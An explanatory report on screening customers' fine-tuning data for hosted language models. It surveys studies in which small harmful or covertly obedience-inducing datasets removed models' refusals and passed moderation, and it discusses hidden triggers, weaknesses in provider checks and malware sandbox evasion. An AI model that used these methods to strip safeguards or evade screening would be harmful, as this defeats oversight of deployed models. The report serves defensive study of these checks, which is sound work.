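# Screening customers' fine-tuning data for hosted language models

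## What can a customer's dataset do to a hosted model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a small, specialised dataset. A company that sells hosted fine-tuning takes a customer's file of examples, trains a copy of its model on them, and keeps the result on its own machines for the customer to use. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customisation or had announced it. Customers usually want something routine, such as a house style or a fixed output format. But the same training can remove a model's safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse requests for malware, weapons instructions and the like, even when the customer doesn't intend it. The provider therefore has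 to decide which jobs to accept, and can do so by reading the data or by running the trained model in isolation first to see how it behaves.

### From an uploaded file to a usable model

Each row of a dataset is one training example. In OpenAI's chat format, a row is a short conversation made up of a system message with standing instructions, a user's message, and the reply the customer wants the model to give. A furniture shop might use "Where is my sofa?" as the user's message and a short, apologetic answer in the shop's own voice as the reply.

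Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the aim down as follows, for $m$ rows with system message $s_i$, user's message $u_i$ and desired reply $a_i$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the base model (the model before the customer's training), and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in those weights. $p$ is the probability that the altered model gives the customer's reply to that prompt. Its negative logarithm is close to zero when the reply is almost certain and grows without limit as the reply becomes improbable, so training changes the weights to make the desired replies more likely. Nothing in the sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals,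 so a change that improves the shop's apologies goes unpenalized even if it also weakens the refusals.

Some services update every weight (full-parameter training). Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, typically under 1% of the total. A few settings control how much training changes the model: the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size (rows per update) and the learning rate (which scales each update). These settings affect safety, as the experiments below show.

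A customer starts a fine-tuning job with a single request. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, a reference page for programmers, the request names a base model, the uploaded file, the training method and the settings. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes a nearly identical request. The service queues the job, trains the model and returns a name, which the customer uses to call the model like any other. The weights never leave the provider. (OpenAI is now closing its service, though its *Supervised fine-tuning* page says existing tuned models will work until their base models retire.) The provider can therefore stop a job before training, when it has only the data, or after training, when it also has the model.

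In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a procedure for scoring replies. The model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI accepts graders that compare strings, measure similarity to a reference text, run the customer's Python script, or use another language model to score replies, and customers can combine several with a formula. A provider that inspects the dataset has to inspect the grader too, because innocuous prompts reveal little about which replies training will reward.

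### The findings of 2023

Research on this question began in October 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They first used openly harmful data, in which each example paired a harmful request with a compliant answer. They then tested the models on 330 separate harmful instructions, covering 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies received the worst score. After five epochs on ten examples, which cost less than 20 US cents, 88.8% did. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

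The test instructions did not overlap with the training rows, so the damage had spread well beyond what the rows contained. Henderson and colleagues, the same team, took this to mean that the training removed a guardrail rather than added a skill. That seems right, and it makes the topics in a harmful dataset a poor guide to where the finished model will misbehave.

As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's screening at the time did not stop any of these jobs. But the openly harmful rows were detectable in principle, since GPT-4, used as a judge, gave the worst score to every example in a hundred-row version. The researchers then tried ten rows designed to make the model more obedient, with no harmful text. Neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of these rows, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies still reached 87.3%.

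The remaining experiment involved no attacker. The team trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that researchers use to make models more helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2's rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories.

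### What later work has confirmed

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 are long out of date, and their makers have since changed their safety training, but the result for openly harmful rows still holds for newer models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on 5,000 rows, 5% of them harmful. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 82% to 4% for the Llama model and from 100% to 6% for the Qwen model. The problem is not confined to small open models. The survey also reviews work by Murphy and colleagues, who got near-maximum harmfulness scores from almost all the models they fine-tuned from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

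The evidence on harmless data is more mixed. In the same survey, fine-tuning on 5,000 rows of Alpaca alone did negligible damage. The Qwen model refused 99% of harmful requests afterwards, and the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%. The survey does report that purely benign rows can break safeguards, but that result comes from a deliberate attack, not ordinary use. By contrast, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a hundred ordinary Alpaca rows raised the rate of harmful replies from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B.

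Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues got those figures with full-parameter training over five epochs. When they switched to LoRA, the same hundred rows left harmful replies at 2.4% and 4.5%, lower than before training. Li and colleagues had used LoRA for a single epoch. But when Guo and colleagues used LoRA with 5,000 rows and five epochs, the Llama figure rose to 44.8%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports a substantial rise after LoRA training on Dolly in models of up to 32 billion parameters, at a learning rate higher than most of these experiments used. The full-parameter run also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by about 14 points, which might have led a customer who tested the model to discard it.

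In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four small models on five harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful replies generally increased in the first two epochs and fell later. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before fine-tuning, while two were about as safe and one was safer. The conclusions also depended on which benchmark and automated judge were used. Harmless data can therefore weaken safeguards, but a provider needs to test its own models under its own settings to know whether it usually does, and by how much.

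Work by Guo and colleagues partly explains why harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. They compared models' internal states before and after such training and found the signal for refusal still present, but outweighed in the final layers by the signal for complying. Copying the final-layer state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusal. *DataShield* (2026) similarly describes how a model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless training, but complies more. Accidental damage therefore looks repairable with little data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten added examples of refusals brought harmful replies back to zero after a hundred-row run.

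### Content, intent and behaviour

A screen might look for harmful content in the rows, harmful intent in the customer, or harmful behaviour in the resulting model. These are easy to conflate because all three are present in the ten-row attack of 2023, but some invented fine-tuning jobs involve only one or two of them.

Suppose the moderators of a web forum upload 8,000 abusive posts, each labelled by a human moderator. Nearly every row contains a slur or a threat. The customer wants to remove such posts, and the trained model only outputs labels. The dataset has harmful content without harmful intent or behaviour, but a filter that counts harmful rows will reject the job. A test of the trained model could also give the wrong result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with single letters, and that Llama Guard,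 a widely used automated judge, marked many of those letters unsafe.

Suppose a customer who plans to flood a travel site with fake positive reviews uploads 2,000 genuine hotel reviews. The data is harmless, and the trained model writes pleasant reviews and still refuses everything it refused before. An honest hotel chain could have uploaded the same file, so the provider can't detect the plan by inspecting the data or the model. Its best chance is to look at who the customer is and how they use the model later.

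Finally, a tutoring company might upload 5,000 homework questions with patient, thorough answers. None of the data is harmful and the company has no bad intent, but the fine-tuned model becomes more compliant in general and will explain to a pupil how to make a weapon if asked. Henderson and colleagues give a similar example of a school app whose makers do not realise that their tuning removed the model's safety measures.

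Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what the provider is looking for. Flagging the tutoring company is a false alarm if the provider is looking for attackers, but a success if it is worried about what its models do. The right response also differs, since the tutor needs a warning and a repaired model, while an attacker should probably lose the account. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) met similar cases in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, where they attributed part of their detector's errors to real but unintended weaknesses in models they had labelled benign. Detection rates from different studies are comparable only if the researchers classified such cases the same way.

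### What the adversary submits and what the provider sees

In most of this work, the adversary is a customer with ordinary access, who can pick a base model from a menu, upload any dataset, adjust a few settings, submit a grader if the service accepts one, and query the finished model. Egler and colleagues describe the adversary's goal as getting harmful help from that model. The adversary cannot read or edit the weights or replace the training procedure. Studies differ in how much they assume the adversary knows about the provider's checks, and results that assume less knowledge are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues also consider attackers who slip malicious examples into training data without controlling the training. A customer who gathered such data in good faith would unknowingly upload the malicious examples and would also be a victim of the attack.

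The provider can see the whole dataset, the base model and the trained model. It can put the same question to both models and compare the answers to isolate what the customer's training changed. Egler and colleagues assume the base model is harmless and look only for what fine-tuning added. The provider doesn't know which questions the adversary intends to ask. This matters most when the trained-in behaviour appears only if the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. The adversary knows the trigger, but the provider has to guess it or find traces of it in the data.

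### How to score a check

Data inspection means judging a fine-tuning job from its dataset, without running the trained model. Sandbox testing means running the trained model in isolation and judging its behaviour before release. They correspond to static and dynamic malware analysis, in which an analyst either reads a suspicious program or runs it where it can do no damage. Only sandbox testing requires the provider to pay for the training before it decides.

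The same few numbers describe how well either one works. Imagine that a provider receives 10,000 jobs and that a check gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless jobs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All jobs | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all submitted jobs that are harmful, here 1%. Only 80 of the 278 flagged jobs are harmful, about 29%, because harmless jobs far outnumber harmful ones. If the base rate were 0.1%, only about 4% of the jobs flagged by the same check would be harmful.

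Many checks produce a risk score instead of a yes or no. Egler and colleagues, for instance, had a language model investigate each job and rate it from 0 to 10. The provider picks a threshold and flags every job at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a check's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC is less useful for screening because it gives weight to thresholds no provider would use,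 such as those that flag a third of honest customers. Two checks can both have an AUROC of 0.85 while one catches half of the harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate and the other catches a tenth.

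## What do providers check today?

Microsoft and OpenAI each check fine-tuning jobs before and after training. Amazon runs an automated check on some jobs but doesn't explain how it works, and Google's overview of Gemini tuning mentions no safety check. None of the documentation cited below gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can judge these checks only by their design and by complaints from customers whose jobs failed.

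### Before and after training

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide from the GPT-4o period, describes two checks, one on the customer's data and one on the trained model. When the customer's file arrives, an automatic scan looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer gets a message naming the failed categories. Otherwise Microsoft trains the model, and before the customer can deploy it, an automated system simulates conversations with it and scores its replies in the same four categories. If harmful replies exceed an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check.

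Customers can't change the thresholds, either directly or through their own content-filter settings. The guide doesn't give the threshold values or specify whether a single severe row is enough to fail a file. The file from the forum that wanted to train a detector for abusive posts would probably fail either way.

Microsoft tests fine-tuned models the same way it tests base models, so the questions presumably come from a standard set rather than from the customer's data. A standard set makes results comparable across jobs, but it is unlikely to contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

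According to Microsoft's current guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job on an OpenAI model gets a usable copy of the partly trained model, but only after the safety evaluations. Customers can also have a finished model deployed automatically, in which case Microsoft's evaluations may be the only tests anyone runs.

OpenAI's guide describes only the test after training. The evidence for an earlier check is an error message that one customer copied into *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, OpenAI's moderation system refused the file because it contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or because it attempts to create outputs that violate them. The first reason suggests row-by-row screening, which scores each row alone and counts the flagged ones. The second reason is broader and might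 cover rows that contain no harmful text, such as the obedience training of 2023, but we can't tell from the message how OpenAI would recognise them.

If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and tests it in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold. When too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. Its list is longer than Microsoft's:

| Kind of content | Microsoft's categories | OpenAI's categories |
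|---|---|---|
| Violence | violence | violence |
| Hate and harassment | hate and unfairness | hate; threatening hate; threatening harassment |
| Sexual content | sexual | sexual; sexual content involving minors |
| Self-harm | self-harm | instructions; stated intent |
| Help with illegal acts | none | illicit |
| Ideology | none | propaganda |
| Advice against OpenAI's policies | none | advice |
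| Sensitive data | none | sensitive; highly sensitive |

The "illicit" row matters most here, because Qi and colleagues found malware and fraud among the weaker categories after fine-tuning, and none of Microsoft's four categories obviously covers either. Microsoft's test would probably still detect a general loss of refusals, since the model would answer violent requests too, but it could miss a loss limited to fewer categories. Microsoft may have added categories since it wrote the guide.

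Both companies tell the customer which categories the model failed, and OpenAI suggests using the results to decide what to retrain. The tutoring company whose model had become too compliant needs this warning, but an adversary also learns something from it.

### Complaints about refused jobs

Several developers have complained on OpenAI's forum that the company rejected harmless fine-tuning jobs. These complaints are anecdotal, and nobody else in the threads had seen the datasets.

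In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI refused a file for its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. The customer had first run the data through OpenAI's public moderation classifier, which scores one text at a time for categories of harmful content, and it flagged nothing, even at a very strict setting. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another developer described the same experience and asked whether OpenAI adds up the risk across all the rows. A second user found the check overly strict and hadn't run into so many of its errors before, but didn't know whether OpenAI had changed its policies.

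If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's file check uses more than its public classifier, which fits the second reason in the error message. But the posters were judging their own data. A malicious customer could write the same complaint, and customers whose jobs went through have little reason to post, so the threads aren't enough to estimate even a rough false-alarm rate.

A third case is more informative because models trained on the same dataset passed a safety test at one time and failed it later. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The tuned model failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and that model failed too. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had rolled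 out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that the developer might need to wait a day or two before resubmitting. The most likely explanation is that a change to the test made it fail acceptable models for a while.

Microsoft's checks may react to more than its public categories of violence, sex, hate and self-harm, though the evidence is thin. A third-party copy of a Microsoft troubleshooting table lists training data with a lot of personal information as the cause of a safety block at deployment, and recommends removing the problematic types of document.

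### Amazon, Google and Together

Amazon Bedrock is a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from several makers. Most of the errors listed in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* concern file formats, size limits and access permissions, but one is a notice that automated tests flagged the job as including material potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS advises the customer to make sure the training data complies with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists. Bedrock therefore does some automated screening for at least one outside company's models. AWS doesn't describe the tests or give a threshold there.

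The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compares eight AI developers. It reports that Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Bedrock. It also reports that safety mitigations were in place, but doesn't describe them.

Amazon also lets customers tune its Nova models, including by reinforcement. In AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies a dataset and a reward function (the equivalent of OpenAI's grader), and the next step listed after training is one-click deployment. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, Amazon may run automated classifiers on the use of customised Nova Forge models, without human review. This monitoring can catch misuse only after the customer has the model.

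Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning covers supported models, dataset limits, regions, quotas and prices, but describes neither a scan of the data nor a safety test of the result. For evaluating a tuned model, it lists the metrics from tuning and validation, and a separate evaluation service that the customer sets up and pays for. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a more recent walkthrough, the sample evaluation measures fluency, and the steps for the web console include no safety check between uploading a file and trying out the finished model. Google may well run checks that it doesn't mention. The Future of Life Institute recorded mitigations as in place for Gemini too, but it cites a page about the Gemini API's safety settings, which filter prompts and replies when the model is in use.

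A data check would have to handle jobs of very different sizes. Google accepts up to 10 million text rows in a single job, far more than any team of people could read, while OpenAI and Microsoft accept as few as 10. Small jobs need checking too, because ten rows were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Microsoft tells customers in its guide that this number "isn't enough to noticeably influence model responses", which may be true of teaching a model a task.

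Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, reserves the right to monitor customers' use for compliance. Its terms of service, updated in May 2026, do not describe any check on training files, although a company would not normally explain such a check there.

### Who may look at the data

A provider could estimate its false-alarm rate by having people review the files it refused, but its privacy commitments may prevent that. Microsoft, for example, evaluates each job in a private workspace dedicated to the customer, in the same geography as the customer's other Azure resources. It doesn't store training data as part of the evaluation, and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. The uploaded file stays in the customer's own storage, where the customer can delete it at any time.

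On its data-privacy page, Microsoft also promises not to use customer data to improve its products without permission. On a plain reading, this means Microsoft can't collect refused datasets to study its mistakes or train a better detector unless customers agree. Microsoft also promises that training data is not available to OpenAI, so the company that presumably knows most about how the models fail never sees the data that Azure customers train them on.

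The privacy rules are looser once a model is in use. If Microsoft's automated monitoring flags a pattern of possible abuse, authorised employees can read the prompts and replies involved, one request at a time and with a manager's approval. Approved customers can opt out of this human review but not the automated review.

Bedrock normally follows a principle of "zero operator access", but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for particular models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that a classifier flags. A programme for eligible customers postpones this until the end of 2026. AWS has thus accepted less privacy for some very capable models, but these rules don't mention training data.

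Together AI lets customers choose zero data retention, under which it stores their data only as long as it needs to process a request. A provider could still screen data under such a rule, but it would have to finish in that time, and nobody could re-examine the data later.

### When the customer runs the training

All of these services, with the partial exception of Together's, take a whole file and return a trained model. Tinker, a service for open-weight models that Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab launched in private beta in October 2025, works differently. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* described it as a set of low-level building blocks that developers can combine into their own training methods.

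As Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* explains, the customer writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer, while the company's machines do the heavy computation. The loop has a few basic calls:

1. The customer's program sends some data and a loss function, a formula for scoring the model's errors. Tinker computes how the weights should change.
2. A second call applies the change.
3. At any point the program can ask the current model for sample replies.
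4. The program repeats these steps as often as it likes, then saves the weights.

The documentation of retrain, an independent tool that works with Tinker, confirms that the dataset loads on the customer's machine and that only the model's computations happen remotely. So Thinking Machines has no complete file to approve before training. Data typically arrives in batches, and the first batch has changed the weights by the time the second arrives. The company could scan each batch and stop the job at the first bad one, but a pattern that shows up only across many rows would become visible only after most of the training.

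Reinforcement learning makes inspection even harder. OpenAI's customers submit their grader, so OpenAI can read it. With retrain, the customer's own machine scores the replies, so Thinking Machines would have to infer the customer's goal from the replies that training reinforces.

Sandbox testing has a similar problem. Microsoft and OpenAI can test a model between training and release, but Tinker customers can talk to the model throughout training, so there is no such interval. Customers can also download their trained weights with a few lines of code, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* provides. The company could still test a model before allowing the download, but that would be its last opportunity, because afterward it can neither monitor the model nor withdraw it.

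Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers submit, by automated or manual review. The company also promises not to use customers' data to develop or improve its technology, which seems to rule out training a detector on it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the weights of the company's own models, forbids attempts to disable or remove those models' safety measures. Violating this rule gives the company grounds to close an account, but someone has to notice the violation first.

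Adding a screen to Tinker would stop some of the customers who depend on the service, but probably not the best-equipped ones. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and train it without a provider, so even a perfect screen would leave that route open. However, Tinker handles models of more than a trillion parameters, and few people have the machines or the skill to train those themselves.

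Thinking Machines Lab treats hosted fine-tuning as a way to keep some control. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes releasing capable models in stages, with monitored access and hosted fine-tuning among the options before full release. Hosted fine-tuning can do this only if customers can't download the resulting model. The January 2026 terms don't let customers download the company's own models unless it agrees in writing.

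### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI, which has the longest list of test categories, is closing its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* sets out the timetable. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job can't start one. On July 2, OpenAI also shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI set an earlier end date for some existing tuned models, including October 23, 2026 for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the 2023 experiments. The notice gives no reason for the closure and doesn't mention safety.

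Customers can still tune OpenAI models through Microsoft. Microsoft's current guide lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview for reinforcement fine-tuning only. The guide also lists four open-weight models. Some features, such as pausing a job, work only with the OpenAI models.

Providers also limit the possible damage by choosing which models to offer for fine-tuning, whatever their reasons. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies in November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for models less capable than their best. Google offered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute listed as its frontier model. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

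More fine-tuning may move to places where no provider can check the data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported growing demand for open-weight models among companies that want cheaper AI they can customise. Thinking Machines released that first model, Inkling, in July 2026, with its full weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Customers can tune it on Tinker, or download it and train it on their own machines.

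## What does malware analysis teach about inspecting versus running?

No provider described above publishes how often its checks on fine-tuning jobs are right. But antivirus companies have long had to choose between reading a suspicious program and running it, and researchers have measured how both methods fail. Some of those failures have close counterparts in fine-tuning, while others depend on facts about programs that aren't true of language models.

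### One file, examined twice

Suppose an employee gets an email with a Windows program attached, described as an invoice viewer. Static analysis examines the file without running it. The quickest form looks for signatures, byte sequences that analysts have found in known malware. If none matches, software can extract features of the file, such as its size, the text inside it and the Windows functions it requests, and pass them to a classifier trained on many labelled files. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) used about 30,000 such features in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. The invoice viewer might request functions for encrypting data and for listing every file on a disk, which is odd for a viewer, although a backup program does both.

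Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that records what the program does. Dambra and colleagues put popular applications and common types of file in theirs to make it resemble an ordinary desktop computer, and ran each program for up to five minutes. They logged the files it touched, the settings it changed, the processes it started and its network traffic. If the invoice viewer encrypts the documents and contacts an unknown server, the analyst can be fairly sure it is ransomware. If it displays an invoice and exits, the analyst has learned less, because the program may be harmless or may not have attacked this time.

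Commercial products use these methods in sequence. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical order, which starts with blocklists and signatures, then moves to static classifiers and finally to analysis of behaviour. Each step receives only the files that the earlier steps couldn't classify. Static methods come first because they use fewer resources and don't require running a file that may be dangerous.

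### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. (His formal paper appeared in 1987, according to the blog post 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024).) A virus, in his definition, is a program that modifies other programs to include a version of itself. Suppose someone has written a checker, D, that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen described a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts:

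- If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is a virus and D was wrong again.

So D can't exist. Cohen used a looser argument about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, to extend the result to detection by behaviour. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, yet people use compilers legitimately. Whether a compiler does harm depends on its input, so judging its behaviour in advance means judging the input by appearance, which he had just shown nobody can do perfectly. A later review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists detecting trigger-based behaviour among the undecidable problems of malware analysis, which no general procedure can always solve.

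The proof rules out a perfect checker, but it doesn't establish how often an imperfect one will err on the programs people actually write. A checker that flagged every program would miss no viruses, but it would be useless. Cohen advised accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise recommends seeking methods that work well in practice.

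The proof doesn't transfer directly to a fine-tuned model, which can't run the provider's checker on itself unless someone connects it to one. A model also accepts only a limited amount of text, so in principle a provider could try every possible prompt. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) allows $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ prompts of just 100 tokens. Ordinary programs could also be checked exhaustively in theory, because real computers have finite memory. In both cases, testing can find harmful behaviour but can't realistically prove that there is none.

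### Disguised contents

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) is the best-known demonstration that disguise can defeat inspection. They rewrote three computer worms that four commercial scanners all recognised, so that each worm still worked but its code was much harder to follow. The scanners then missed the worm in 8 of the 12 combinations of scanner and worm. The other four detections relied at least partly on data that the rewriting had not changed. A more advanced research tool, which looked for code that copies the program elsewhere on the disk rather than for fixed bytes, missed all three rewritten worms.

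An attacker could accept the larger size and slower speed that the disguise caused. When Moser and colleagues applied it to ordinary Linux programs, the code more than tripled in size on average, and programs that do heavy computation took about 50% longer to run. Flagging every file that looks disguised would cause false alarms, because honest companies also disguise their code to protect it from competitors.

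Three worms is a small sample, and the researchers designed the disguise to defeat static analysis. Dambra and colleagues studied everyday malware, using 67,000 malicious programs from 670 families and 16,611 harmless programs. They trained the same type of classifier on static features, on dynamic features and on both, and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious files caught with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). The static classifier scored 0.957, the dynamic one 0.926 and the combined one 0.948. About 22% of the malicious files had been compressed or protected with an off-the-shelf tool, and the team found no correlation between the use of such tools and accuracy. Common disguises therefore don't seem to hurt a classifier trained on many examples of them.

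Many programs did too little in the sandbox, which hurt the dynamic classifier's performance. In over half of the malware families, roughly three-quarters of the samples had gaps in their behavioural record. Even so, the dynamic classifier perfectly separated 465 families from harmless software, while the static classifier did so for 242. Behaviour seems to be the better evidence when the sandbox records enough of it.

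I wouldn't conclude from this that inspection beats running in general.

At least 20 antivirus engines already recognised over 93% of the malicious files in the test set. Kaya and colleagues argue that such test sets leave out many of the hard cases that behavioural analysis has to handle in practice.

### What a sandbox sees

For *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs, 86% of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. They recorded which blocks of code ran and when, and excluded the roughly 10% of programs that did almost nothing. Of the code that ran within 15 minutes, 98% had run within the first two minutes. But on average, only 22% to 24% of a program's code ran, depending on how the team counted.

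Harmless programs had about the same coverage as the malware, so most of the unused code is presumably ordinary, such as error handling and features that nobody used. But some of it may be malicious. One family of banking malware in the study tries to inject code into particular programs and exits if none of them are running, as happened in this sandbox. Running it for longer wouldn't have helped, but installing those programs might have.

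Delayed action was a minor problem. About 14% of the malicious programs paused at least once, but only 3.1% paused for more than three minutes in total. A sandbox can also skip a pause by moving the program's clock forward, as the researchers' sandbox did. But when they submitted a harmless test program to online services, only four of the 32 sandboxes that ran it shortened its pauses.

Programs that behave differently depending on their surroundings are harder to deal with. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, analysed 183,340 programs for 53 known ways of detecting or obstructing analysis. The share of malware using at least one rose from 32% in samples from 2016 to 40.4% in samples from 2020. Among harmless programs it was 8.4%. The study counted only documented techniques, so the true share may be higher, although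 some programs use these techniques for innocent reasons. Checks for virtual machines became less common over the period. Maffia and colleagues suggest this is because many companies now run their servers on virtual machines, which makes those machines worth attacking.

Defenders do fairly well against known checks in newer measurements. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, tried a public collection of 228 checks on four major sandboxes, and 17 still worked against at least one. They also built a tool in which a language model reads the record of a program that quit early, finds the check that likely made it quit, and writes a rule that makes the sandbox skip that check. If the rule fails, the tool revises it and runs the program again. In a test on 334 real malware samples, the tool got past the evasion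 in 79% of cases.

But a sandbox also has to keep up with changes in ordinary computers. The same group's *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) found that traces of newly common software reliably separated seven sandboxes from three real computers, while older virtual-machine checks no longer did.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Kaya and colleagues measured what happens when a detector leaves the laboratory. They had recordings of about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs from customers' computers in more than 100 countries, made by an antivirus company in 2018. The company's earlier checks had failed to settle any of these files. The researchers tested behavioural classifiers on the recordings and set the false-alarm rate at 1%:

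| Where the classifier learned | Where the team tested it | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox, standard samples | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with a harder mix of samples | about 60% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | about 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | about 49% |

The harder mix in the second row imitates the files that remain after earlier checks have removed the easy ones. Much of the further drop to 17% comes from differences between sandboxes and real computers. For example, malware that detects a sandbox often quits at once, so the classifiers learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware. That shortcut fails on a customer's computer, where the malware detects no sandbox and keeps running. The data is old and the malware sample is small, but the fall from 95% to 17% is too large for either to explain.

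### A dataset is not a program

A static analyst reads the code that will run, while a provider inspecting data reads only the training material, whose effect depends on the base model and the settings. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the same harmless rows did great damage or none depending on the training method, which nobody could have predicted from the rows alone. The trained model's weights are the closest counterpart to the program file, but they have none of the readable strings or function names that a static analyst can search for.

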